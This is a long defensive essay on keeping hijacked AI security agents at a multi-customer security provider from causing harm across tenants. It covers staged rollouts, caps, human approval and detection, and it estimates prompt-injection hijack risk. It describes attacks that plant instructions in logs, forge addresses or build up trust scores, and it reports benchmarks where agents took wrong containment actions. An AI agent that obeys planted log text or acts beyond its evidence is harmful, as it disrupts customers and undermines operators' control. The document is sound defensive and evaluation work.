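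Ordinary database software can do this without a language model. It should accept only values in a strict format, such as a hash or an internet address, and return only numbers and dates. If it returned file names, an attacker could put an instruction in the name of a file at the dental practice, and that instruction could enter the law firm's run.

The service has to read records from every customer, so its credential has the broad access that the agent runs no longer have. This is safer than giving the same credential to an agent, because the service runs only queries its developers wrote and has no tools for changing anything. Developers should still treat the service as a valuable target.

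Even a count can reveal information about another customer. An attacker with a tenant of their own could use a new malicious file there and at the hospital, then watch the agent's case notes. If the count rose from one to two, the attacker would know that the provider had recorded the file at another customer. The service could report any count below five as "fewer than five", but this would hide the first few victims of a new attack, when the comparison is most useful. It could instead show small counts only to the provider's analysts.

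Attackers can also influence the counts. An attacker could send harmless requests from one address to many customers' websites to make the address look familiar and therefore safe. An agent should treat a high count as one piece of evidence and check how the address behaved in its own customer's logs before deciding.

Fixed questions also miss patterns that nobody anticipated. Analysts can look for those, perhaps with a separate agent that reads data across customers but has no response tools. Text planted in any customer's data could reach that agent and cause it to describe the evidence falsely, so its findings should go to a person, with links to the original events, and not directly into other agents' runs.

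Some products already separate monitoring across customers from work on each customer's systems. In Swimlane's *AI SOC MSSP*, each customer has its own tenant, which sends selected case and threat-intelligence updates to a central one. Analysts monitor all customers from the central tenant, while remediation happens in each customer's own tenant. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR stores each customer's data separately and lets a provider use a main tenant, which holds no data, to search alerts.

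Swimlane's arrangement lets the provider limit what reaches the central tenant, while Palo Alto Networks' arrangement in Cortex XDR avoids a central copy that someone could steal. A provider would still have to restrict either one before connecting an agent to it. Case updates in Swimlane's central tenant may include text that an attacker wrote. In Cortex XDR, the provider also administers its environment from the main tenant, so an agent there would need an account that can search alerts but change nothing.

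## Limiting actions that affect many customers at once

Some changes, such as blocking an attacker's new server, have to reach every customer. The provider can't limit these changes by giving each agent run a credential for only one customer, so it has to control how they happen.

### What one bad update did in July 2024

A change sent to every customer at once can do widespread damage even without an attacker. CrowdStrike's security sensor runs on customers' machines, partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensor small files of detection rules, and on 19 July 2024 one of those files crashed Windows machines. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

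According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash occurred because rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the missing value caused no problem. One of the new rules specified what that field had to contain. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its data in memory, and Windows crashed.

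A separate program checked new rules before release, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had also relied on a stress test in March and on four earlier rules of the same type that had worked. None of them had needed the 21st value.

CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, starting with its own machines and then early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it did not release rule files in stages. The company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online afterwards but did not restore those that had already crashed. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

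A wrong blocklist entry is unlikely to crash a computer, but a provider can easily make the same mistake of testing its software carefully while treating its blocklist as data that needs less testing.

### Agents that contain too eagerly

AI agents may also propose such changes too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated break-ins each. Every break-in began with a phishing email and ended with an attempt to steal data. The model had 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, some with planted instructions, and to contain the attack by isolating machines, blocking domains or resetting accounts.

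| Model | Incidents where it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents where it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 33 of 40 incidents (82.5%), though only about 30% of its actions were wrong. All four models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against other targets as well. GPT-5.2 looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions.

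Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated, but much of its lower error rate comes from acting less often. It made at least one mistake in 72% of the incidents where it acted, about as often as DeepSeek and Gemini. Every incident contained a real attack, so Sonnet's inaction left 15 attackers free to continue. The scoring did not penalise this.

GPT-5.2 was tested on only 40 incidents, so its true rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. Barnes did not compare the models with human analysts, and the models are now about a year old. *SecRespond* (2026), a newer test of 23 models on compromised cloud machines, found that they reliably discovered problems that had raised an alert but struggled to finish the clean-up. That is a different weakness, so the result doesn't show whether current models still take containment actions too readily.

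An agent that wrongly isolates a machine affects one customer, but at a provider with 400 customers, a wrong entry in a shared blocklist could affect all of them. An agent that is eager to act is also easier to deceive, and it proposes more actions, which makes caps and human approval harder to manage.

### The agent proposes and another program applies

The agent should have no credential for any shared object. To change one, it should write a proposal, and a separate program with no language model in it should check the proposal and make the change.

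Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* presented one such design, called Agent-Lock, in February 2026. The agent fills in a fixed form with the action, its target, a justification, a risk level, references to the evidence and a way to undo the action. A rule engine then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The check took 54 milliseconds on average, while the model took two to five seconds to answer.

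Regardless of the evidence, Agent-Lock's engine blocks every disruptive action against Tier-0 machines, which are an organisation's most important ones, such as the server that checks everyone's sign-ins. Addington proves that an attacker who manipulates one log record per decision therefore can't make the agent disrupt a Tier-0 machine. The proof assumes that the list of these machines is correct, that tools have no hidden side effects, and that the attacker can't change the list or Agent-Lock's code.

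The limit of one record seems unnecessary because the rule doesn't use the logs. The list matters much more. Agent-Lock treats an unlisted machine as Tier-0, which is a safe default, but it refreshes the list hourly and keeps copies for up to an hour, so an entry could be nearly two hours out of date.

This guarantee offers little protection for a shared blocklist. Blocklists mostly contain outsiders' addresses, which don't appear in any customer's list of machines. Treating every unlisted address as Tier-0 would stop the provider from blocking anything new. The provider would also need to maintain a complete list of the outside services its customers depend on.

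Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times, and compared it with an unguarded GPT-4 agent. The agent handled 98% of genuine threats correctly without Agent-Lock and 94% with it. Agent-Lock cut harmful or incorrect actions from 14% to zero on harmless anomalies, and from 22% to zero on cases with planted instructions or forged logs. The form without the rules left these rates at 10% and 18%, so most of the benefit came from the rules. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiment covered only the checks on individual actions.

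A checking program can also contain the same mistake as the change it checks, as CrowdStrike's did. So the provider should try each new kind of shared change on real test machines as well as checking its format.

### Values from trusted fields

An attacker can plant text that gives the agent a false address to block. To prevent this, the program that applies changes can accept only values from trusted parsed fields, which the provider's software extracts from a log in a known format. Suppose someone tries to log in to the dental practice with the username "block 203.0.113.7". The program would accept the address in the source-address field, which records where the login came from, but reject the one in the username.

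In 2026, Xuan Dong Nguyen demonstrated the danger on a deployed security system in which a model read logs and changed the firewall without human involvement. The attacker had no access to the security system and could only cause activity on a monitored machine. Without defences, the system took a harmful action in 3 of 8 scenarios. In one, it blocked the gateway connecting its own network to the outside. With the full defence, which required every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted parsed field, the attacks succeeded in none of the 8 scenarios.

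This experiment is closer to the blocklist route than the earlier ones, because the model's decision changed a real firewall. But Nguyen used one model and one deployment, and did not test whether harm could spread between customers. Zero successes in eight scenarios is consistent with a true success rate as high as 37%. The full defence may also include other measures, so the rule about fields may not fully explain the result.

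Agent-Lock has a related check that rejects a high-impact action if the evidence comes from a source with a low trust score. When Addington switched this check off, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. The 8 of 10 result is hard to reconcile with the unguarded agent's 22% error rate on a set that included cases of the same kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

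The rule about fields does not stop a model from acting too readily. Barnes counted how often a model used a value that appeared only in planted text, which is the error this rule should prevent. GPT-5.2's rates for the three grades of planted text total 32%, but it did something wrong in 82.5% of incidents, so most of its mistakes must have involved values from elsewhere.

**Forged addresses.** An attacker can also forge the source address, so an address taken from a parsed field may still be false. In October 2024 someone forged the addresses of relays in Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays. The attacker sent packets that asked to open connections and gave the relays' addresses as the sender, so the relays appeared to be scanning the receiving networks for weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*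 reports that automated complaints took some relays offline and that the attack aimed to get relays onto blocklists. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) says that investigators found the source of the packets and shut it down on 7 November, more than two weeks after the complaints began.

No language model was involved, but an agent that reads the same logs could propose the same wrong block. Requiring reports from several customers wouldn't help much, because an attacker can send forged packets to 200 customers almost as easily as to one. Requiring a completed connection is better, because both sides have to exchange packets to complete one, and an attacker using a forged address normally never receives the replies.

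*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a different defence, which hides dangerous tools from an agent until a stored value authorises their use. Planted instructions never succeeded when that value was genuine, but succeeded 25% of the time when the attacker could forge it.

Trust scores have a further problem because an attacker can earn trust. Agent-Lock updates a source's score τ after each incident by the formula

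τ_new = (1 − η)τ + ηy

where y is 1 if the evidence led to a good outcome and 0 if it didn't, and η determines how quickly the score changes. If η is 0.1, sixteen good outcomes in a row raise a score from 0.5 to just above 0.9. An attacker with a tenant of their own could supply sixteen pieces of genuine evidence and then one false one. The provider should at least keep separate scores for each customer, so that trust earned in the attacker's tenant doesn't apply to the hospital's logs.

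### A cap on customers changed per hour

A cap on actions limits the damage a wrong change can do before someone notices. Agent-Lock caps disruptive actions against each machine and user account within a set period. It also calls in a person if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. Addington's experiment did not test either limit.

A provider shouldn't copy these limits unchanged, because adding an address to a shared blocklist counts as one action even if it affects 400 customers. The cap should instead count affected customers, for example by letting automatic changes reach at most 20 customers an hour. It should also apply to all of the agent's runs combined, because if each run had its own cap, an attacker could trigger 50 alerts to get 50 times the limit.

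A patient attacker can stay below a cap. Three actions a minute would never trigger Agent-Lock's rule, but they add up to 4,320 a day. At 20 customers an hour, a bad change would reach all 400 in 20 hours. The cap is useful only if someone reviews the changes in the meantime, so a provider with no analysts on duty at night needs a lower cap for those hours.

An attacker could also deliberately use up the allowance to delay a block on their real server. When the allowance runs out, the program should call an analyst who can approve more changes. Limiting the share any one customer's cases can use would stop the dental practice's attacker from using the whole allowance.

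### A few customers first

After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began releasing rule files in stages as well. A new file goes first to a small trial group, then to successively larger groups, which the company calls rings. CrowdStrike waits after each step to see whether the machines have problems, and withdraws the file if they do. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* quotes a company vice president, Adam Meyers, telling a congressional subcommittee that this process was already in place.

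CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can give test machines and critical systems different update schedules, or keep their systems on a particular version. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

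A provider with 400 customers might apply a change to 4 of them, then 40, then all, waiting ten minutes between steps. Even a short wait catches a fault that appears immediately. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sent a faulty setting to its whole network within about a minute (Cloudflare, 2025). Automated alerts led it to declare an incident within three minutes, but by then the fault was already affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

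Waiting is less useful for catching faults that only some customers would notice. If the blocklist contains an address that hospitals use to exchange medical scans, a trial on four accounting firms won't reveal the problem. The trial group should therefore include customers whose logs contain traffic to that address.

A trial may also miss a rule that makes sensors ignore an attacker's program, because the only sign may be a drop in alerts, which looks like an improvement. The provider should test such a rule by replaying recordings of past attacks and checking that the system still detects them. Addington recommends similar replays before changing Agent-Lock's own rules.

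The provider also has to test how it undoes changes. Cloudflare's outage began when its staff used a switch for quickly disabling faulty rules. They had never used the switch on that type of rule before, and using it exposed an error that had been in the software for years.

### Approval by a person

After the Ghostjacking demonstration, IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommended human review of alerts and logs. For changes that affect several customers, the difficulty is deciding which ones need human review. A sensible threshold would depend on how many customers the change would affect, how easily the provider can undo it, and whether it would hide future alerts.

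If the threshold for human approval is too low, analysts will get more requests than they can judge. If just 1% of Arctic Wolf's 200,000 weekly investigations led to a proposed shared change, an analyst would have to decide on one about every five minutes, day and night. Analysts that busy may approve requests without reading them, and an attacker can add to their workload. For this reason, Addington treats analysts' attention as scarce and designed Agent-Lock to interrupt them as little as possible without relaxing its fixed rules.

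Besides the agent's summary, the approval screen should show the exact change, the number of customers who use the affected address or program, and the original log entries.

A provider can measure how well approval works by adding false proposals to the queue. If analysts approve 3 out of 20, an attacker who gets five false proposals into the queue has a 56% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the decisions are independent. The program should therefore stop accepting proposals from a customer's cases after two or three rejections, until someone has investigated.

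### Automatic expiry

An expiry time on blocks limits how long a mistake lasts. Agent-Lock gives emergency rules a time limit and requires a review afterwards, and a provider can do the same for blocks. An agent's block might last an hour, or a day if an analyst approves it. Expiry is also useful because attackers often abandon their servers, and someone else may later get the blocked address.

Expiry can't repair damage that has already happened. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many customers needed days to recover. An attacker can also wait for a correct block to expire and then return. But if the agent can renew blocks by itself, a false one may never expire. Renewal should require evidence from after the original block, and a person should approve repeated renewals.

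### The case for speed

All these controls except expiry can delay protection. An attacker working at the pace of the ConnectWise sign-ins, which came a few seconds apart, could try about 200 customers during a ten-minute delay. A provider that delayed every block by an hour would protect many customers too late.

Security companies also make these changes often. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike sends out 10 to 12 content updates a day. Weber (2024), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices*, says that Microsoft can't put its daily detection updates through the process it uses for monthly software releases. The daily updates still go to Microsoft's own devices and early-access customers first, but they move through the stages faster. Microsoft accepts less testing for these updates, but it limits the damage they can do by keeping them out of the kernel,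 so a bad one is less likely to crash a machine.

A rough calculation can help a provider decide when to wait. Suppose there are N customers and the first group contains n of them. Let q be the chance that the change is wrong, w the cost of a wrong change to one customer, a the expected number of extra break-ins during the wait, and b the cost of one break-in. If the wait would reveal any mistake, waiting is worthwhile when

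q(N − n)w > ab

With 400 customers, a first group of 4 and a 2% chance of error, the left side is about 8w. If waiting leads to one extra break-in, waiting is worthwhile only when a break-in does less than about eight times the harm that a wrong change does to one customer. The provider should immediately block an address that no customer uses, because a mistake would do almost no harm, but should wait before blocking a popular document-sharing service, because that could stop work at hundreds of customers. The 2% is an average over ordinary proposals and doesn't apply to an attacker, who will choose the most damaging proposal that the controls let through.

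A provider could use different speeds for different changes. The figures below are starting points for a provider with 400 customers, not tested values.

| Proposed change | Release | Approval | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address that no customer has used before the attack | All customers at once, under a separate hourly limit on such blocks | None | 1 hour |
| Block an address that several customers use | 4 customers, including some that use it, then 40, then all | One analyst | 1 day |
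| Change a response playbook | Test tenant, then the same groups | One analyst | None, but a review after 30 days |
| Stop alerts about a program | Replay of past attacks, then the same groups | Two analysts | 7 days |

The fast path for unused addresses is an exception to the cap of 20 customers an hour. It depends on the provider's records of which addresses customers use, so gaps in those records could let a harmful block through. For example, an address that a hospital contacts only once a month might look unused if the provider checks only the past week.

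People may also skip controls when they are in a hurry. Cloudflare's December outage happened while the company was rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the main protective change gradually. During that release, staff also switched off an internal testing tool, thinking this would not affect customers. They made this second change through a system that sent it everywhere within seconds, and it caused the outage.

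An earlier, longer Cloudflare outage in November also followed a change that spread too fast. InfoQ (2026) describes the company's plan to release configuration changes in stages and automatically reverse any that cause problems. Cloudflare announced on 1 May that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

A provider will still need an emergency route for attacks that spread too fast for the normal stages. Only a person should be able to open it, after checking the original events, because an attacker can easily fake urgency in a log entry.

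## Estimating how many customers one hijacked agent could harm

A provider choosing between these controls needs a rough estimate of how much damage each would prevent. It can make one by hand from five numbers: the chance that planted text hijacks a run, how many runs read the text, how many customers the run's credential covers, how fast the agent acts, and how long it takes to stop the agent. Kaseya's ratio of 25 businesses per direct customer can't be used for this estimate because it comes from a different kind of system.

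### An example with 2,000 customers

Let h be the probability that the planted text hijacks a run that reads it. If the runs are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one hijack in n runs:

1 − (1 − h)^n

If h is 1% and 100 runs read the text, the chance that at least one is hijacked is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. n is the number of runs, not log lines. An attacker's 5,000 failed logins may trigger only one run, because triage agents such as Sophos's group related detections into a single case.

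A hijacked agent can't act on more customers than its credential covers, or on more than it has time for. The number of other customers it harms is therefore at most

the smaller of (E − 1) and (r × t)

E is the number of customers in the credential's entitlement, the same set that appears in the reach formula. The agent acts on r customers a minute, and t is the number of minutes until someone stops it. Subtracting one excludes the customer whose logs contained the text that hijacked the agent.

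Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers, its agent can act on 20 of them a minute, and its staff need 30 minutes to stop it. The agent could act on 600 customers before being stopped. The table compares four designs. In the last one, the tool server lets the agent make changes for five other customers and then waits for a person.

| Design | Limit from the credential | Limit from time | Other customers harmed | Multiplied by 63% |
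|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for all customers | 1,999 | 600 | 600 | About 380 |
| One credential per group of 50 | 49 | 600 | 49 | 31 |
| One customer per run | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| One credential for all, with a cap of five | 1,999 | 600 | 5 | 3 |

The last column is useful for comparing designs but not for planning a response. With one credential for all customers, the attack harms nobody 37% of the time and up to 600 customers the rest of the time. Because 380 is an average across both outcomes, a provider planning for a single incident should prepare for 600.

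The text also has a 26% chance of hijacking two or more of the 100 runs. Two hijacked runs could together act on 40 customers a minute, so r, like the cap, should cover all the agent's runs combined.

### One write to an open blocklist

Now suppose the agent can add entries to a blocklist that all 2,000 customers share, and nothing checks what it writes. One hijack then reaches all 2,000 customers under every design in the table, because neither the entitlement nor the agent's speed limits how many are affected. Multiplying by 63% gives about 1,270 customers.

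The cap of five doesn't help here if it counts actions instead of affected customers. A provider that split its credential into groups of 50 but left the blocklist open would have reduced the credential figure from 600 to 49, while the blocklist figure stayed at 2,000.

The entry reaches every customer, but if it blocks an address that only 300 of them use, it harms only those 300. An attacker will look for an address that many customers need, so 2,000 is still a reasonable worst-case figure. The estimate needs a separate line like this for each shared object the agent can change.

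### Which number matters most

The next table shows how the expected number of customers harmed changes when one input is varied at a time. It leaves out the design with one customer per run, where that number is always zero if the confinement works.

| Change to the example | Chance of a hijack | One credential | Groups of 50 | Cap of five | Open blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 380 | 31 | 3 | 1,270 |
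| h is 0.1% | 10% | 57 | 5 | 0.5 | 190 |
| h is 10% | Over 99.9% | 600 | 49 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 10 runs read the text | 10% | 57 | 5 | 0.5 | 190 |
| 1,000 runs read the text | Over 99.9% | 600 | 49 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Staff stop the agent in 5 minutes | 63% | 63 | 31 | 3 | 1,270 |
| Staff stop the agent in 2 hours | 63% | 1,270 | 31 | 3 | 1,270 |

Making the model ten times harder to hijack has about the same effect as cutting the attacker's attempts by 90%, so an attacker can offset a better model by trying more often. With 1,000 runs, halving the per-run hijack chance h from 1% to 0.5% still leaves the chance of at least one hijack above 99%.

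When one credential works for all customers, the time it takes to stop the agent usually matters most. The agent takes about 100 minutes to reach every customer. Before that point, halving the time to stop it halves the damage, however often the attacker tries. In the ConnectWise attack, the sign-ins that Huntress timed lasted 141 minutes, and ConnectWise suspended the service two days later.

In the other designs, response time hardly affects how many customers are harmed. An agent with a credential for 50 customers needs less than two and a half minutes to act on the other 49, so the size of the group determines the damage. An agent with a cap of five reaches that limit in 15 seconds. With the open blocklist, a faster response shortens the time the bad entry is in force but doesn't reduce the number of customers who receive it.

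The formula omits the chance that the confinement has a flaw, which is the most important number for a provider that confines each run to one customer. If an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a run can find a credential for all customers, the expected damage is 2% of 380, or about 8 customers. That is more than the 3 expected with a cap of five and no confinement. Using both the cap and confinement reduces the expected damage to below 0.1 customers.

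### Runs that fail together

The formula for the chance of a hijack assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to be hijacked. But all the runs use the same model and standing instructions, so a text that hijacks one run will probably hijack the next.

Suppose one planted text in fifty hijacks half the runs that read it, and the other forty-nine never work. The average h is still 1%. If an attacker picks one text and 100 runs read it, the chance of at least one hijack is only about 2%, but a text that works hijacks about 50 runs. If the attacker writes a new text for each run, the chance goes back to 63%. An attacker who already has a text that works needs only five runs for a 97% chance of at least one hijack.

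Published tests show this kind of clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is much too high.

The formula can give too high an estimate even when attacks rarely work. In Anthropic's coding tests with the earlier version of Shade, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the formula predicts at least one success in about 18 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 7. The same tests suggest that a provider can overestimate a defence by looking only at the average success rate. Probes cut that rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of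 scenarios that Shade eventually broke fell by less than half, from 31 to 18.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of how often an attack works once an attacker has found an effective text. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks on the models each had originally hijacked, the attacks worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. So an h of 0.5% may be right while an attacker is still searching for an effective text, but far too low once the attacker has one.

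An attacker could also practise on a strong public model and send the provider only the texts that worked, which would keep the failed attempts out of the provider's logs. The 44 attacks in that selection that worked against Opus 4.5 also worked against every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%.

These rates are hard to apply to a security agent. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for a single-turn attack. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, which makes little difference to a hospital whose server has gone offline. Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

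### Adjusting the formula for clustering

An auditor who wants a cautious estimate can multiply the number of runs, n, by the average chance of a hijack per run, h. If h is the true average for those runs, the chance of at least one hijack can't exceed n × h, however strongly the runs are correlated. For 100 runs, that limit is 10% if h is 0.1%, but an uninformative 100% if h is 1%.

A provider with test data can do better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success differ from case to case, following a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Easy cases break early and hard ones remain, so the success rate rises more and more slowly. If S(m) is the share of cases broken within m attempts, the share broken within a larger number M is approximately

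S(M) = 1 − (1 − S(m)) × (m/M)^α

A low α means that the remaining cases are hard to break. Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes in each case, but two measured points are enough for a rough estimate. For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. This tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the unbroken share by 0.56, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If the pattern continued, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 79%.

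Feng and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks, in which a user asks a model directly for harmful material. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the independence formula to each request's measured rate gave an average error of 12 percentage points, usually because the formula predicts no successes in 1,000 attempts for a request that had none in 100. Nobody appears to have tested the method on planted log text, and the fitted values apply only to the mix of cases that produced them.

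### The same text at every customer

Clustering also affects the design that looked safest, which confines each run to one customer. This stops damage from crossing between customers, but an attacker may be able to write to all of them directly. Anthropic points out that if an attack works, sending the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

Suppose an attacker sends a web request containing planted text to each of the 2,000 customers, and each request triggers a run. If the runs were independent and h were 1%, the text would hijack about 20 of them, and each would harm its own customer. With the clustered texts described above, 49 attacks out of 50 would hijack no runs, and the other would hijack about 1,000. The expected number is 20 in both cases, but a provider might cope with 20 damaged customers and would probably be overwhelmed by 1,000.

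Groups of 50 customers have a similar weakness. The provider has 40 groups, and an attacker who planted a working text at one customer in each could reach nearly every customer. The figure of 49 assumes the text is in only one group.

### Customers who have more to lose

A count of customers gives an hour without a server the same weight at an accounting firm as at a hospital. A provider can instead weight each customer by the harm it would suffer. For example, if a provider has 2,000 customers, including 50 hospitals, and isolating a server does 100 times as much harm at a hospital as at any other customer, each hospital gets a weight of 100 and each of the other 1,950 customers gets a weight of 1.

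With one credential for all customers, 600 random victims would have a combined weight of about 2,100. But if the agent can look up customers by name, an attacker can tell it to start with the hospitals. The agent would get through the hospitals in two and a half minutes, for a weight of 5,000, and the other 27 and a half minutes would add only 550. The 1,400 customers it did not reach would account for about a fifth of the weight of all customers, compared with 70% if the victims were random.

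Weights also affect how a provider should group its customers. If it put all the hospitals in one group, as it naturally might, perhaps because the same analysts look after them, text planted at one hospital could harm the other 49, which have a combined weight of 4,900. If it spread the hospitals evenly, no group would have more than two, and an attack on one group could harm other customers with a combined weight of at most 247. With the cap, five hospitals would have a combined weight of 500, so a provider might reasonably require approval for any action on a second hospital.

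The chance of success also differs between actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rates and the consequences varied widely between tasks. One task was to send a harmless email, while another was to steal a user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A provider should therefore estimate h separately for searching another customer's logs, isolating a machine and writing to a blocklist.

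### Measuring h with decoy tenants

A provider can measure h with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. The test agent should have the same model, instructions and tools as the real one, but its credential should cover only a few decoy tenants and a copy of the blocklist that no customer uses. The testers use text planted in one decoy's logs to instruct the agent to act on another decoy or to add an address to the copied blocklist.

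The estimate should count a hijack whenever the tool server's log shows that the agent attempted the planted action, even if the server refused it. The calculation already accounts for the credential's limits elsewhere, so counting only successful calls would count those limits twice.

The testers should identify a hijack by the effect of a call, such as which decoy it isolated, rather than its wording. *LogJack* counted only exact copies of the planted command, which can miss real harm. For example, one model detected an attack, removed the part that served as a distraction and ran the rest.

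Estimating this harm also requires runs on harmless logs, because an overeager agent may isolate the wrong machine even without planted text. *LogJack* tested every model five times on each of ten harmless logs. If the agent acts on the wrong decoy in 3% of runs with planted text and 2% without it, the text probably accounts for only about one percentage point.

### How many clean trials are enough

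If the true hijack rate is h, the chance of seeing no hijacks in T independent trials is (1 − h)^T. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/T, so 300 trials with no hijacks give a limit of about 1%.

| Upper limit on h | Clean trials needed | Chance of a hijack in 100 runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | About 300 | 63% |
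| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1% |

A provider that has run 300 clean trials therefore can't rule out the 63% chance in the original example. To show that an attacker with 100 runs has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, it would need about 5,840 clean trials, or 58 for each run the attacker can trigger. That much testing is feasible. At 89 seconds each, the response time that Sophos reports, the trials would take about six days in sequence, or 14 and a half hours with ten at a time.

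Most published tests are much smaller. Pandey and Bhujang used 120 malicious entries for each combination of attack, defence and task, so even a combination with no successful attacks could have a true success rate of 2.5%.

If the attack succeeds in one of the 300 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If the testers then correct the agent's instructions, they should run a new set of trials on the corrected agent rather than drop the one trial and report the other 299 as clean.

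The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but runs of the same text are clustered. If testers run 30 texts ten times each and see no hijacks, they have 300 clean trials, but the share of texts that would work could still be nearly 10% because they tried only 30. It is better to use many different texts a few times each. If a text works, it should be run more times to find out how reliable it would be for an attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest success rates among individual queries grow predictably as the number of queries increases. They used this pattern to forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Testers should therefore record a rate for each text as well as the overall total.

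The quality of the texts probably matters more than their number. CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for the Claude model using one set of tasks, then tested them on held-back tasks. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. A provider can do the same by letting its red team revise its texts on some decoy cases for as long as it likes, then freezing the texts and measuring h on new cases.

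Even a careful test can't put an upper limit on the success rate of an attack the red team didn't think of, so the provider should repeat the calculation with h set to 100%. The results are then 600, 49, 0 and 5 for the four designs and 2,000 for the open blocklist, and none depends on how well the model resists attacks.

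## Detecting, stopping and reporting damage that has spread

If a hijacked agent gets past the controls, the damage depends partly on how soon someone notices. In the Sophos article *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar points out that security software on a machine can detect what runs but not why, so a destructive command from an authorized agent looks normal. The provider is better placed to notice than any one customer because it can compare its agents' behavior across all customers.

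### Signs that a hijack has crossed between customers

The clearest sign is an action affecting one customer that the agent justifies with evidence from another. For example, the agent might isolate a hospital's server and give a failed login at a dental practice as the reason. If the platform records which customer owns each log event, ordinary software can check before the action runs whether that customer is the one it would affect. If each run serves only one customer, a single mismatch is enough to justify stopping it.

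However, the agent writes its own explanation, and a hijacked agent may cite a genuine hospital event or nothing at all. The software should therefore also check which events the agent read during the run. An agent that read only the dental practice's logs has no good reason to touch the hospital's systems, whatever explanation it gives.

Another sign is the same unusual action at several customers within minutes. The right alarm threshold depends on how often the action normally happens. Suppose the agents of a provider with 2,000 customers isolate about 20 servers a day in total, at unrelated times. Three or more isolations would fall in the same ten-minute interval by chance about once every 17 days, and four or more about once every 500 days, so a threshold of four would cause few false alarms.

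A hijacked agent acting on 20 customers a minute would set off that alarm after 12 seconds. If the alarm only sent a message, the agent could continue until staff responded, so the alarm should also pause further isolations automatically. It should hold them for an analyst rather than cancel them, because a real attack on many customers also produces a burst of isolations, which those customers need. An attacker could avoid the alarm by acting on one customer an hour. A daily count would catch this, since 24 extra isolations would more than double the usual total.

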